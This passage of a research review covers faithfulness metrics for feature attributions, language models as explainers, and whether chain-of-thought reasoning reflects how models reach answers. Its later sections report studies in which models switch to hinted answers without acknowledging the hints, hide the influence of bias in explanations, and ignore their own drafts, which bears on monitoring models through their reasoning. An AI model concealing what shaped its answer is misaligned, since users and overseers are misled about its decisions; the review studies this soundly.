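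Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found that measures of faithfulness also disagree on tabular data, leaving users unsure which explanation to choose. Some tests favour particular methods by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods built to make their attributions add up to the change in the prediction automatically pass a test for that property. Tests that remove features usually ignore whether an attribution is positive or negative, according to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024). They could therefore give the same score to an explanation that lists bankruptcy as a reason to refuse a loan and one that lists it as a reason to grant the loan.

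Two sensible measures can disagree even about a simple model. Suppose a bank adds 0.6 to an applicant's score if she has a permanent job or a guarantor, and 0.3 if she has a clean credit record. An applicant with all three scores 0.9. One explanation of her score names only the job, and another names only the credit record.

| Feature named | Score with only that feature | Score without that feature |
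|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Clean credit record | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A sufficiency test, which keeps only the named feature, ranks the job higher because the job alone preserves more of the score. A comprehensiveness test, which removes the named feature, ranks the credit record higher because the guarantor makes up for the missing job. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can contradict each other.

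### Unrealistic inputs

Most of these tests alter the input, so they have the same weakness as LIME and SHAP. In M4, deleting pixels in random order lowered the network's confidence nearly as much as deleting the ones that Grad-CAM ranked highest (0.599 against 0.628). This is probably because a photograph full of holes is unlike anything in the network's training data, whichever pixels are missing. A drop in confidence is then only weak evidence that the deleted pixels were important.

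The replacement value matters too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the value that replaced the deleted parts of the image. The bank's point system shows how this can happen. With small amounts of noise, PGI gives a higher score to the explanation that ranks the job first. If the test instead sets each feature to zero, an applicant who earns $60,000 and has spent five years in her job loses 30 points for income and 10 for the job, so the explanation that ranks income first scores higher.

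Researchers have several ways to reduce the problem. M4's second measure subtracts the effect of deleting the least important pixels. This removes much of the damage common to both deletion orders, so random pixels score almost zero. OpenXAI adds only a little noise, so its altered records stay close to real ones. But the noise can still produce impossible records, such as a defendant with 2.7 previous convictions, and small changes favour methods that measure sensitivity to small changes. In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model after removing the features, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. However, the test then evaluates a new model, which may have learned to use other features.

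Akter and colleagues (2026) accept these limits in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They treat the tests as one kind of evidence about what a model relies on and do not expect them to determine how good an explanation is.

### Benchmarks and proposals from 2025 and 2026

Some recent benchmarks control the alterations more carefully. When a test compares attribution methods on a language model, it may remove more information for a method that spreads importance over many words than for one that picks out a few, which makes the comparison unfair. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss of information. Its results also show whether a method finds a few words that are enough to support the answer or covers the evidence more broadly.

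*XAI-Units* (2025) uses unit tests, which in software engineering are small checks of one behaviour at a time. *DeepFaith* (2025) evaluates explanations of images, text and tables with ten measures. Shanklin and colleagues report that it also combines ten measures to train a new explanation method. If a method is trained on the same measures later used to grade it, good grades are weaker evidence that its explanations are faithful.

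Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single measure is correct for every use, because an attribution is ambiguous. It could mean that the prediction depends on a feature, or that the feature is enough to support the prediction. They ask evaluators to specify which meaning they are testing, which altered inputs are relevant to it, and how to combine the results. PGI, PGU and six other measures fit this scheme but differ in these choices. The evaluator must then justify the choices based on the purpose of the explanation.

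Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the adverse-action notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of Shapley values that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to using a particular measure of faithfulness. They conclude that the legal setting justifies some of the choices behind that measure and leaves others open.

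The choice of comparison can change the reason an applicant receives. The official interpretation of the rules gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose the bank's applicant earns $60,000 and has been in her job for five years. If people who just passed average $80,000 and five years, she is ten points behind on income and level on the job. If all applicants average $62,000 and nine years, she is one point behind on income and eight behind on the job. The notice would give income as the main reason under the first method and time in the job under the second.

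## Language models as explainers of other models and of themselves

To use LIME or SHAP, a person has to choose between them, run some code and interpret a list of numbers. A language model can make this easier by turning a question in plain English into the right calculation. It can also replace the explanation method by identifying the features that matter from another model's inputs and outputs. People also often ask language models to explain their own answers. The Harvard group has studied all three uses, mostly with models from 2020 to early 2024 that are much weaker than today's.

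### TalkToModel

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022; published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2023) presented a system that answers typed questions about a model trained on tabular data. In one example, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. TalkToModel answers that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of them and would predict it for 69.9% after the change. The user then asks how important BMI is for this group, and learns that it ranks 2.86 on average among eight features.

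The language model in this system only translates. The researchers defined a small formal language with commands such as "filter" (select some records), "change" (alter a feature), "explain" (calculate attributions) and "cfe" (find counterfactual explanations). TalkToModel then works as follows:

1. It adds the feature names from the user's dataset to the formal language.
2. It inserts these names into templates to produce 20,000 to 40,000 sample questions with their translations, and trains Google's language model T5 on them.
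3. When the user asks something, T5 translates it piece by piece. The system sets the probability of any piece that would break the grammar to zero, so the result is always a command it can run.
4. It runs the command and inserts the results into prewritten sentences.

The question about BMI becomes a filter for age above 30, followed by a command that ranks BMI. If the user then asks about "these people", another command retrieves the last filter.

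Since the sentences are prewritten, the language model can't invent an attribution. But it can mistranslate the user's question, which produces a correct answer to a different question. To test this, the researchers had crowd workers rephrase 50 questions for each of three datasets. The largest T5 model translated 63.5% of the questions exactly for German Credit, 66.4% for COMPAS and 76.8% for the diabetes data. For questions that combined commands in ways the training examples did not, the rates were 24% to 51%. TalkToModel's answers repeat the condition they apply to, such as "age greater than 30", so the user has a chance to notice a mistranslation.

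TalkToModel also selects which attributions to show. It runs LIME with four different kernel widths and KernelSHAP once, scores each explanation in almost the same way as OpenXAI's PGI, and shows the highest-scoring one. If two scores are within 0.01 of each other, it uses the more stable explanation.

Like PGI, this score favours methods that measure sensitivity to small changes. For the bank's applicant, the explanation that ranks time in the job first would probably score highest, even if she had asked which feature earned her the most points. The user sees only the top-scoring explanation unless she requests a particular method, so she doesn't learn that the others disagreed.

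The user study had 45 health workers, almost none of whom had experience with machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each participant answered five questions about a diabetes model using TalkToModel and five similar ones using a popular point-and-click dashboard.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Health workers: answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
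| Machine-learning specialists: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning specialists: answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

About 73% of the health workers said they would rather use TalkToModel in future, but only seven of the 13 specialists did. One specialist preferred to look at the data personally rather than get an answer within seconds.

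Two questions accounted for nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard. Both were about the most important features for one patient and took several clicks to answer. The study therefore shows that TalkToModel makes results easier to find. The correct answers to questions about importance were presumably whatever the software had calculated, so the study doesn't show that the attributions were faithful or that they helped anyone decide when to trust the model.

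### GPT-4 in place of LIME

TalkToModel still relies on LIME and KernelSHAP for its attributions. In *In-Context Explainers* (2023, originally titled *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?*), Kroeger, Ley and colleagues tested whether a language model could produce them itself. They made 16 slightly altered versions of a record, gave GPT-4 the changes and the black box's outputs, and asked which features mattered most. The features were labeled with letters so that GPT-4 couldn't guess from a name that, for example, income matters for a loan.

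The researchers compared three prompts. In the plain prompt, they told GPT-4 to think about the question and explain its reasoning before answering. In the guided prompt, they told it to score each feature from 0 to 100 and insert that feature into a running ranking. In the imitation prompt, they showed it other records with explanations from an existing method such as LIME, then asked it to supply the explanation for a new record.

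For logistic regression, the researchers treated the coefficients as the correct explanation, as OpenXAI does. This table gives the average rank agreement with the coefficients for the top one to three features, over 100 records per dataset:

| Method | Blood donors | COMPAS | Credit card default | Adult Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
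| GPT-4, guided prompt | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| SHAP | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Random attributions | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Kroeger and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's explanations are comparable to those of established methods. That is roughly true for a neural network, where the guided prompt's PGI was 90% to 98% of the plain gradient's, although even random attributions reached 78% on the blood-donor data. For logistic regression, GPT-4 did much worse than the plain gradient and LIME. It did better than SHAP, but the benchmark treats coefficients as correct, which puts SHAP at a disadvantage.

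LIME had 1,000 altered copies in this comparison. When it had only 16, as GPT-4 did, the two were about equally faithful. LIME improved with more copies, but GPT-4 got worse, probably because it had trouble with long prompts. GPT-4 also tended to list features alphabetically when they seemed about equally important. With the plain prompt, it named the correct top feature on COMPAS only about 1% of the time.

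With the imitation prompt, GPT-4 often scored nearly as well as the method it was copying, sometimes after only four examples. But for logistic regression, the plain gradient ranks the features in the same order for every person, so GPT-4 only had to repeat the order it had seen. SHAP's order varies from person to person, and a similar average score doesn't show that GPT-4 reproduced SHAP's explanation for each person.

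A dishonest company can deceive LIME with a classifier that gives harmless answers to altered copies of an input, and the same method could presumably deceive GPT-4 when it works from such copies.

Researchers have continued to test language models as explainers. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) examines how GPT-4 Turbo and two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, explain credit-risk models. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests language models with questions about decisions in a formally described environment. Their answers can be checked with model checking, which works out the correct ones from the formal description. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) warns that language models may make up explanations and may give very different ones if the prompt changes.

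### Attributions as hints in a prompt

Attributions can also help a language model answer questions. Krishna, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models*, developed a method called AMPLIFY, which adds hints based on attributions to the worked examples in a prompt. It has four steps:

1. Train a small language model on the task. The researchers used GPT-2, which has about 125 million parameters, because calculating gradients for GPT-3's 175 billion would be expensive and outsiders have no access to them.
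2. Collect questions that the large model answered wrongly, and keep those on which the small model was most confidently wrong.
3. Calculate which five words in each question contributed most to the small model's score for the correct answer.
4. Put these questions into the large model's prompt with the correct answers, and add a sentence to each that names the five words as important clues.

The researchers tested AMPLIFY on seven tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and invalid arguments. GPT-3's average accuracy was 56.8% with ordinary worked examples, 58.0% with reasoning written by people, and 67.2% with AMPLIFY. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 60.8%, 62.9% and 72.7%. AMPLIFY's gain over ordinary examples ranged from 2 to 28 percentage points, depending on the task and model.

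These gains don't show that the attributions are faithful, because the attributions describe GPT-2, while GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 gives the answers. A word can also be a helpful clue even if neither model relied on it before.

The paper's other comparisons support this reading. When the researchers chose the examples whose explanations scored best on a faithfulness test, average accuracy was 64.3% for GPT-3 and 69.7% for GPT-3.5, about three points lower than with the standard selection. When they chose the examples at random but kept the hints, accuracy was only 59.3% and 62.0%. Most of the improvement therefore depended on which questions were in the prompt. The main experiments did not test how much the key words contributed, which would require keeping the same questions and replacing the key words with random ones.

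### Plausible reasons for a model's own answers

A language model can also explain its own answer. For the review "The movie was boring but visually ok", it might list "boring" as the word that made it choose "negative", or state that it would have chosen "positive" if the word had been "great". It can also write out its reasoning step by step. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls all of these "self-explanations" and argues that they tend to be plausible but are not necessarily faithful.

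Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to training. A language model first learns to imitate human text, including the explanations people give. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The raters can judge whether an explanation is coherent, but they can't see whether it matches the model's computation. This training therefore rewards plausibility, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect it may even make explanations less faithful. Their paper is a review and has no new experiments to test this.

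Lakkaraju made the same argument to AI2050. She called language models "deceptively explainable" and gave the example of the doctors who were convinced by reasons that had no effect on the predictions. She did not name a study, so her account is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.

The review describes a similar, hypothetical case in which a model predicts epilepsy. The model's explanation cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, but its prediction depends on the number of days since her last appointment. A doctor who reads the explanation has no reason to question the prediction.

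Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a student who asks a model what 5! is. The useful explanation is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model had memorized the answer. They conclude that medicine, finance and law need faithful explanations, whereas teaching and storytelling mainly need plausible ones. The student can also check the multiplication without knowing anything about the model, because it explains why the answer is 120. The doctor can't check the reasons for the epilepsy prediction by reading them, because they are claims about the model.

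Researchers can check such claims by changing part of the input. The answer should stay the same if the explanation treats that part as unimportant, and should usually change if the explanation cites it as important. In one of the review's examples, a model judges whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. It chooses option B, "plausible", and explains that throw-ins are common in football. After the researchers swap the two options, it chooses B again, which now means "implausible", and explains that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throw-ins. Neither explanation mentions the order of the options.

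### Confidence and consistency

Readers need a way to tell which self-explanations are reliable. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) prompted InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate their own confidence, using 100 questions from each of five sets of mathematical and common-sense problems. The stated confidence averaged 94.46% and was often 100%, so it was of little use for deciding which explanations to trust.

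They then measured how consistent the explanations were. They either reworded a question in ten ways or asked it five times with a setting that makes the model's answers more random, and calculated

(1/N) · Σ agreement(eᵢ, e)

where e is the original explanation, eᵢ is one of the N new ones, and the sum runs over all of them. For lists of important words, agreement is the share of the top three that appear in the same position, like the rank agreement that Krishna and colleagues used for the disagreement problem. For written reasoning, a separate model judges whether each step in one explanation has an equivalent in the other.

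Tanneru and colleagues report that more consistent explanations also tend to be more faithful, but the evidence is weak. They compared averages for the five datasets, not individual explanations, and for written reasoning only four of the five fit the pattern. Their faithfulness test for word lists is also close to a test of consistency. They replaced the important words with synonyms and checked whether the new explanation listed the synonyms in the same positions. A model could pass by naming the same kinds of words every time, even if those words had no effect on its answer.

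They also claim that correct answers come with more consistent explanations than wrong ones. For written reasoning, this difference was statistically significant in four of ten comparisons for InstructGPT and in none of the ten for GPT-3.5.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper with almost the same title, proposes uncertainty estimates with statistical guarantees that hold even for noisy medical questions. But as with BayesLIME's intervals, a reliable uncertainty estimate doesn't by itself show that an explanation is faithful.

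### Newer tests, and the problem of training

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) presents a more direct test, which compares the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that influenced the answer. To measure that influence, a second language model changes one concept in the question, such as a patient's age, while keeping the text realistic. A statistical model then estimates each concept's effect, both on single questions and across the dataset.

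Suppose a language model rejects a loan application 80% of the time and gives the applicant's short credit history as the reason. If the same application shows a long credit history, the model still rejects it 80% of the time. If the application has a man's name instead of a woman's, the rejection rate falls to 40%. The explanation cites a concept that has no effect on the rejection rate and omits one that changes it by 40 percentage points.

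Matton found both kinds of error. On a task designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias on the answers. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had influenced the model. These results provide the kind of evidence that Lakkaraju's story about the doctors lacked.

Other studies suggest that plausibility and faithfulness can improve together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured faithfulness by replacing some of a model's internal activations, and used GPT-4o to grade plausibility. The two scores were positively correlated, and models trained to follow instructions did well on both, although the sample was small. *LExT* (2025) tested models on medical questions. Llama and Gemma scored well on both measures, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron scored poorly on both. But these studies compare whole models, and a model with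 good average scores can still give a doctor a convincing but false reason.

It's not clear how to train a model to explain itself faithfully. Agarwal and colleagues suggest fine-tuning it on expert datasets in which the explanations follow correct reasoning, or putting examples of faithful explanations in the prompt. But a model fine-tuned on correct medical reasoning might learn to write plausible explanations, like those a good doctor would give, without using that reasoning to reach its diagnoses. Specialist training doesn't seem to be enough either, since Meditron was trained specifically on medical texts and still scored low in *LExT*.

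To train for faithfulness itself, developers would need to know what influenced each answer. They could find out with interventions like Matton's, then reward the model for naming the concepts that had an effect. But the model might learn to do well on that test without becoming more faithful in general. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that different tests rely on different assumptions and that their conclusions vary across tasks and models. Developers who trained a model with one test would therefore have to check it with others.

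### Judging self-explanations by their usefulness

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit language models. The tests assume that a model reasons the same way whenever it gives the same answer, that it treats similar inputs similarly, and that each part of the input contributes separately. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may still call a review negative after researchers remove every negative word, because it relies on what it learned in training. Altered text may also be so unnatural that the model refuses to answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the model's answer.

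Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore want researchers to also judge self-explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For instance, a language model could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who could judge the arguments on their merits regardless of how the model produced them. A language model could also put technical attributions into plain words, with checks to prevent it from adding false claims. TalkToModel's prewritten sentences are a strict check of this kind.

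One reply is that these problems call for better tests. Researchers can measure how often harmless rewording changes an answer and look for effects larger than that. Mayne and colleagues did something similar when they reworded a question to check whether one model's counterfactuals had failed only because its predictions were unstable. Matton's method addresses the problem of unnatural text by making realistic changes. If an explanation cites words whose removal makes no difference, the test has arguably found an unfaithful explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

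Usefulness also often depends on faithfulness. Advice that leads a rejected applicant to spend a year correcting the wrong problem isn't useful, however sensible it sounds. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it". But they also recommend self-explanations for audits of automated decisions. To find out whether a model used race, an auditor needs a true account of the model, which a list of good arguments for its decision won't provide.

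Usefulness is not easy to measure either. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong, so asking users whether an explanation helped them isn't enough. A better test would compare how often people make the right decision with and without the explanation, and include many cases in which the model is wrong.

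## Whether a language model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for those that follow. The written steps can therefore influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the model doesn't have to use them. It may be able to work out the answer from the question through internal calculations that never appear as text, and still write out steps that lead there. It may also leave out something that did influence the answer, such as a remark by the user.

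### Four ways to test a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested written reasoning by changing it and observing the answer. Suppose a language model has to calculate the score of the bank's applicant. The model writes that her income gives her 30 points, that her time in the job gives her 10, and that the total is 40. Researchers could then make any of these changes:

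| Change | Result if the reasoning is faithful |
|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning off after the first step and ask for the answer | The model often fails to answer 40 |
| Change "10 points" to "20 points" and let the model continue | The model answers 50, or points out the error |
| Reword the steps without changing their meaning | The model still answers 40 |
| Add to the question that a loan officer thinks the score is 45 | If the answer changes to 45, the reasoning mentions the loan officer |

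The cutting test shows whether the model needs the written steps, which is not quite the same as whether they accurately describe its internal calculation. A model that can add 30 and 10 without writing anything down will answer 40 wherever the steps are cut, so it fails the test even if it adds the same two numbers internally. This may be why Lanham and colleagues found that smaller models often reasoned more faithfully than larger ones, and that models were less faithful on easier addition problems.

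### Three attempts to make reasoning more faithful

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, from Lakkaraju's group, tried to improve faithfulness as measured by the cutting test. They gave the model the question with a growing number of its own steps, and recorded the probability of the answer it had given after the full reasoning. If p(t) is that probability after a share t of the steps, the faithfulness score is

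∫₀¹ (1 − p(t)) dt

which is the area above the curve. Suppose the probability of answering 40 is 0.1 with no steps, 0.2 after one, 0.6 after two and 1 after all three. With straight lines between these points, the score is 0.55. If the probability is 0.9 with no steps and 1 from the first step on, the score is only about 0.02.

The researchers used algebra problems (AQuA), logic puzzles (LogiQA) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Before any attempt at improvement, the three models had these results:

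| Accuracy / faithfulness score | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% / 0.49 | 56% / 0.21 | 90% / 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% / 0.64 | 47% / 0.40 | 64% / 0.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43% / 0.61 | 38% / 0.41 | 56% / 0.23 |

Ley and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are less faithful. But GPT-4 answered the TruthfulQA questions equally well without a chain of thought, so its low faithfulness score may mean only that the questions were easy for it. The title of another paper, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), suggests the same explanation.

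The researchers tried three remedies:

- **In-context examples.** They put worked examples in the prompt, including ones whose reasoning had high faithfulness scores.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama further on similar examples. Technical problems at OpenAI prevented them from testing a fine-tuned GPT-4.
- **Activation editing.** They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the activations of each of Llama's attention heads (components that pass information between words), whether the reasoning would score above the median. While Llama was answering, they shifted the activations of the two, four or eight most predictive heads in the direction associated with higher scores.

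They selected examples in eight ways. They either generated one chain of thought per question or kept the most faithful of ten, then chose examples at random or by score, with or without those that had led to wrong answers. (For fine-tuning, they used all the examples instead of a random selection.)

In-context examples raised the score significantly in 12 of 72 comparisons, where about four significant differences would be expected by chance. Half of the 12 were for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 0.04 to at most 0.11 and accuracy fell from 90% to between 81% and 89%. Fine-tuning raised the score significantly in 10 of 48 comparisons. Six of these were for GPT-3.5 on LogiQA, where the score rose from 0.40 to between 0.47 and 0.51, but the same model's score did not rise significantly on AQuA. Activation editing produced no significant improvement, and the best heads and settings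 differed between datasets.

Faithful examples also had little advantage over other training data. For GPT-3.5 on LogiQA, training on the most faithful examples gave a score of 0.51, and training on all the examples gave 0.49. For Llama on the same dataset, training on questions and correct answers without reasoning raised the score from 0.41 to 0.65, far more than any of the training with reasoning did. These results suggest that the models were not learning to be faithful from the faithful examples.

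Ley and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings, which favours plausible reasoning, may work against faithfulness. The models could also have learned to imitate the examples without relying more on their own steps. The measure also limits the possible scores. If GPT-4 can answer a question without written steps, it can't score highly on it unless it becomes worse at answering directly.

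The paper also reports that fine-tuning Llama for faithfulness on TruthfulQA reduced accuracy by about 20% relative to a version trained on correct answers, which reached 75%. The versions trained on examples with reasoning scored 50% to 61%, which is not clearly worse than the unmodified model's 56%.

### Fine-tuning for a specialist task

Developers also fine-tune models for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, such as improving their answers to medical questions. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) examined how this affects written reasoning. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical exam questions, common-sense questions or school mathematics, then tested each fine-tuned model on all three. Only the mathematics training included reasoning steps.

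The researchers cut the reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps, replaced the later steps with dots, or reworded them, then counted how often the answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer is a bad sign when steps were cut or replaced with dots, because it suggests that those steps didn't matter. It is a good sign after rewording, because it suggests that the answer depended on the meaning of the steps and not on particular words.

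Llama became less faithful after training on the medical or common-sense questions. Its answers changed less often when steps were missing and, on average, more often when the wording was different. Training had little effect on the faithfulness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper's summary reports an average decrease in faithfulness across four datasets, but the evidence comes mainly from the smallest model.

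At least some of Llama's loss of faithfulness after fine-tuning was a loss of reasoning, as one example shows. The question described a man with a painful eye and mentioned a photograph, although the prompt contained only text. Before fine-tuning, Llama claimed that the photograph showed an ulcer typical of herpes simplex and concluded that he had herpes simplex, but then chose a different option, herpes zoster. After fine-tuning, it wrote almost the same sentence about his pain and blurry vision in step after step. Those sentences contain no diagnosis, so they can't have led Llama to its answer.

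The researchers suspect that Llama fitted too closely to questions that required little reasoning. But training on answers alone raised Llama's faithfulness scores in the study by Ley and colleagues. The two studies used different questions, and neither explains why their results differ. Lobo and colleagues caution that faithfulness measures are still at an early stage and that their findings may need to be revisited.

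### Drafts and answers in reasoning models

Newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, first write a long draft in which they try different approaches and correct themselves, then write the final answer, often with a short explanation. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Xiong, Qi and colleagues, including Lakkaraju, asked whether the steps in the draft affect the draft's conclusion and whether the final answer follows from the draft.

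To answer the first question, the researchers inserted a step that misstated the multiple-choice options into the draft, then let the model continue. One version of the step moved every option along by one letter, so that option B became option C. The other put a mistake into the option that the draft had favoured.

Suppose the draft favours option B and the inserted step relabels that option as C. The model should conclude C if it accepts the new labels, or B if it points out the mistake, and the test counts both results as faithful. If the model seems to accept the new labels but still concludes B, the inserted step had no effect on its conclusion. The researchers inserted the false step near the beginning, middle or end of the draft, and wrote it either as a normal continuation or as a second thought.

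To answer the second question, they changed the draft's conclusion. They either added a bare statement that another option was correct or had GPT-4o-mini write a plausible argument for it. They then asked the model for its final answer, both immediately and after letting it explain itself. They measured how often these two answers were the same, and how often the final answer matched the altered conclusion.

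The tests ran six open models on 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 88 easier questions about world facts from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Four were "distilled" models, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, and their names in the table show their size in billions of parameters. The other two, QwQ-32B and OR1-32B, had further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

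| GPQA / MMLU | Inserted step handled faithfully | Same answer with and without an explanation | Answer matches the altered conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 46% / 57% | 49% / 80% | 40% / 78% |
| R1-8B | 46% / 49% | 68% / 78% | 44% / 57% |
| R1-14B | 55% / 65% | 71% / 93% | 46% / 65% |
| R1-32B | 58% / 68% | 67% / 95% | 41% / 82% |
| QwQ-32B | 58% / 66% | 84% / 86% | 20% / 13% |
| OR1-32B | 56% / 68% | 67% / 78% | 30% / 50% |

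The inserted steps usually had more effect when they looked like second thoughts. On the science questions, QwQ handled the shifted labels faithfully 69% of the time when the step was a second thought and 40% when it was a normal continuation. The second thoughts a model writes by itself may not be as important. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes research which found that such reflection mostly confirms the answer a model already has.

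The explanation after the draft could also change the answer. In one question about Tunisia, the researchers made the draft conclude that the answer was B, 39%. QwQ chose B when it had to answer immediately, but when it explained itself first, it argued that 39% didn't fit the data and chose A, 24%. Anyone monitoring the model would therefore have to read the explanation as well as the draft.

QwQ's low match with the altered conclusions is harder to interpret. If a draft argues for A over several pages and ends with an unsupported claim that the answer is B, a careful reader would still choose A. A model that does so may be relying on the whole draft except its last sentence. The larger models tended to follow a plausible argument more often than a bare statement. When R1-32B could explain itself before answering the science questions, it followed a plausible argument 43% of the time and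 a bare statement 17% of the time. Xiong and colleagues agree that ignoring a wrong conclusion can make the answer more accurate, but they wanted to know whether people could monitor or control a model through its draft.

They also suggest that reinforcement learning makes models follow their drafts less closely. The best evidence is OR1, which is R1-32B after such training. OR1 matched the altered conclusions less often than R1-32B did, by 11 percentage points on the science questions and 32 points on the factual ones. But this compares only one pair of models, and OR1 handled inserted steps about as faithfully as R1-32B.

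The main figures come from drafts written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, so the models were continuing reasoning they had not written. When they worked from their own drafts, the results for inserted steps were similar. How often the answer matched the altered conclusion varied more, and for R1-14B on the science questions it rose from 46% to 59%.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

These experiments change the reasoning, whereas hint tests change the question and so can reveal an influence that is absent from the reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that hints that had changed the model's answer appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended their test to 12 open models.

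Young asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer. Whenever the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that it depended on the hint. Young compared these judgements with those of a second method, which searched for keywords and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

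| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
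| All 10,276 switched answers | 69.7% | 82.6% |

With Claude as the judge, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size. But the rates depend heavily on the judge. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the 12 models with 68% when Claude judged, and first with 99% under the second method. That method's keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning then bases the answer on something else.

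DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in this test, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young's hints were more explicit, which could explain some of the gap. Claude may also have judged acknowledgment by a broader definition, and the model may have changed since the earlier test. A faithfulness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and judge were used.

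Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. A model that is unsure of a science question may give a different answer whenever the wording changes, and will sometimes pick the hinted option by chance. It would then have no influence from the hint to report. This could matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which produced only 650 switches in nearly 6,000 attempts.

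In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young infers that models recognize the hints and systematically suppress them in their answers. A simpler explanation is that the answers are short summaries. In either case, a user who sees only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

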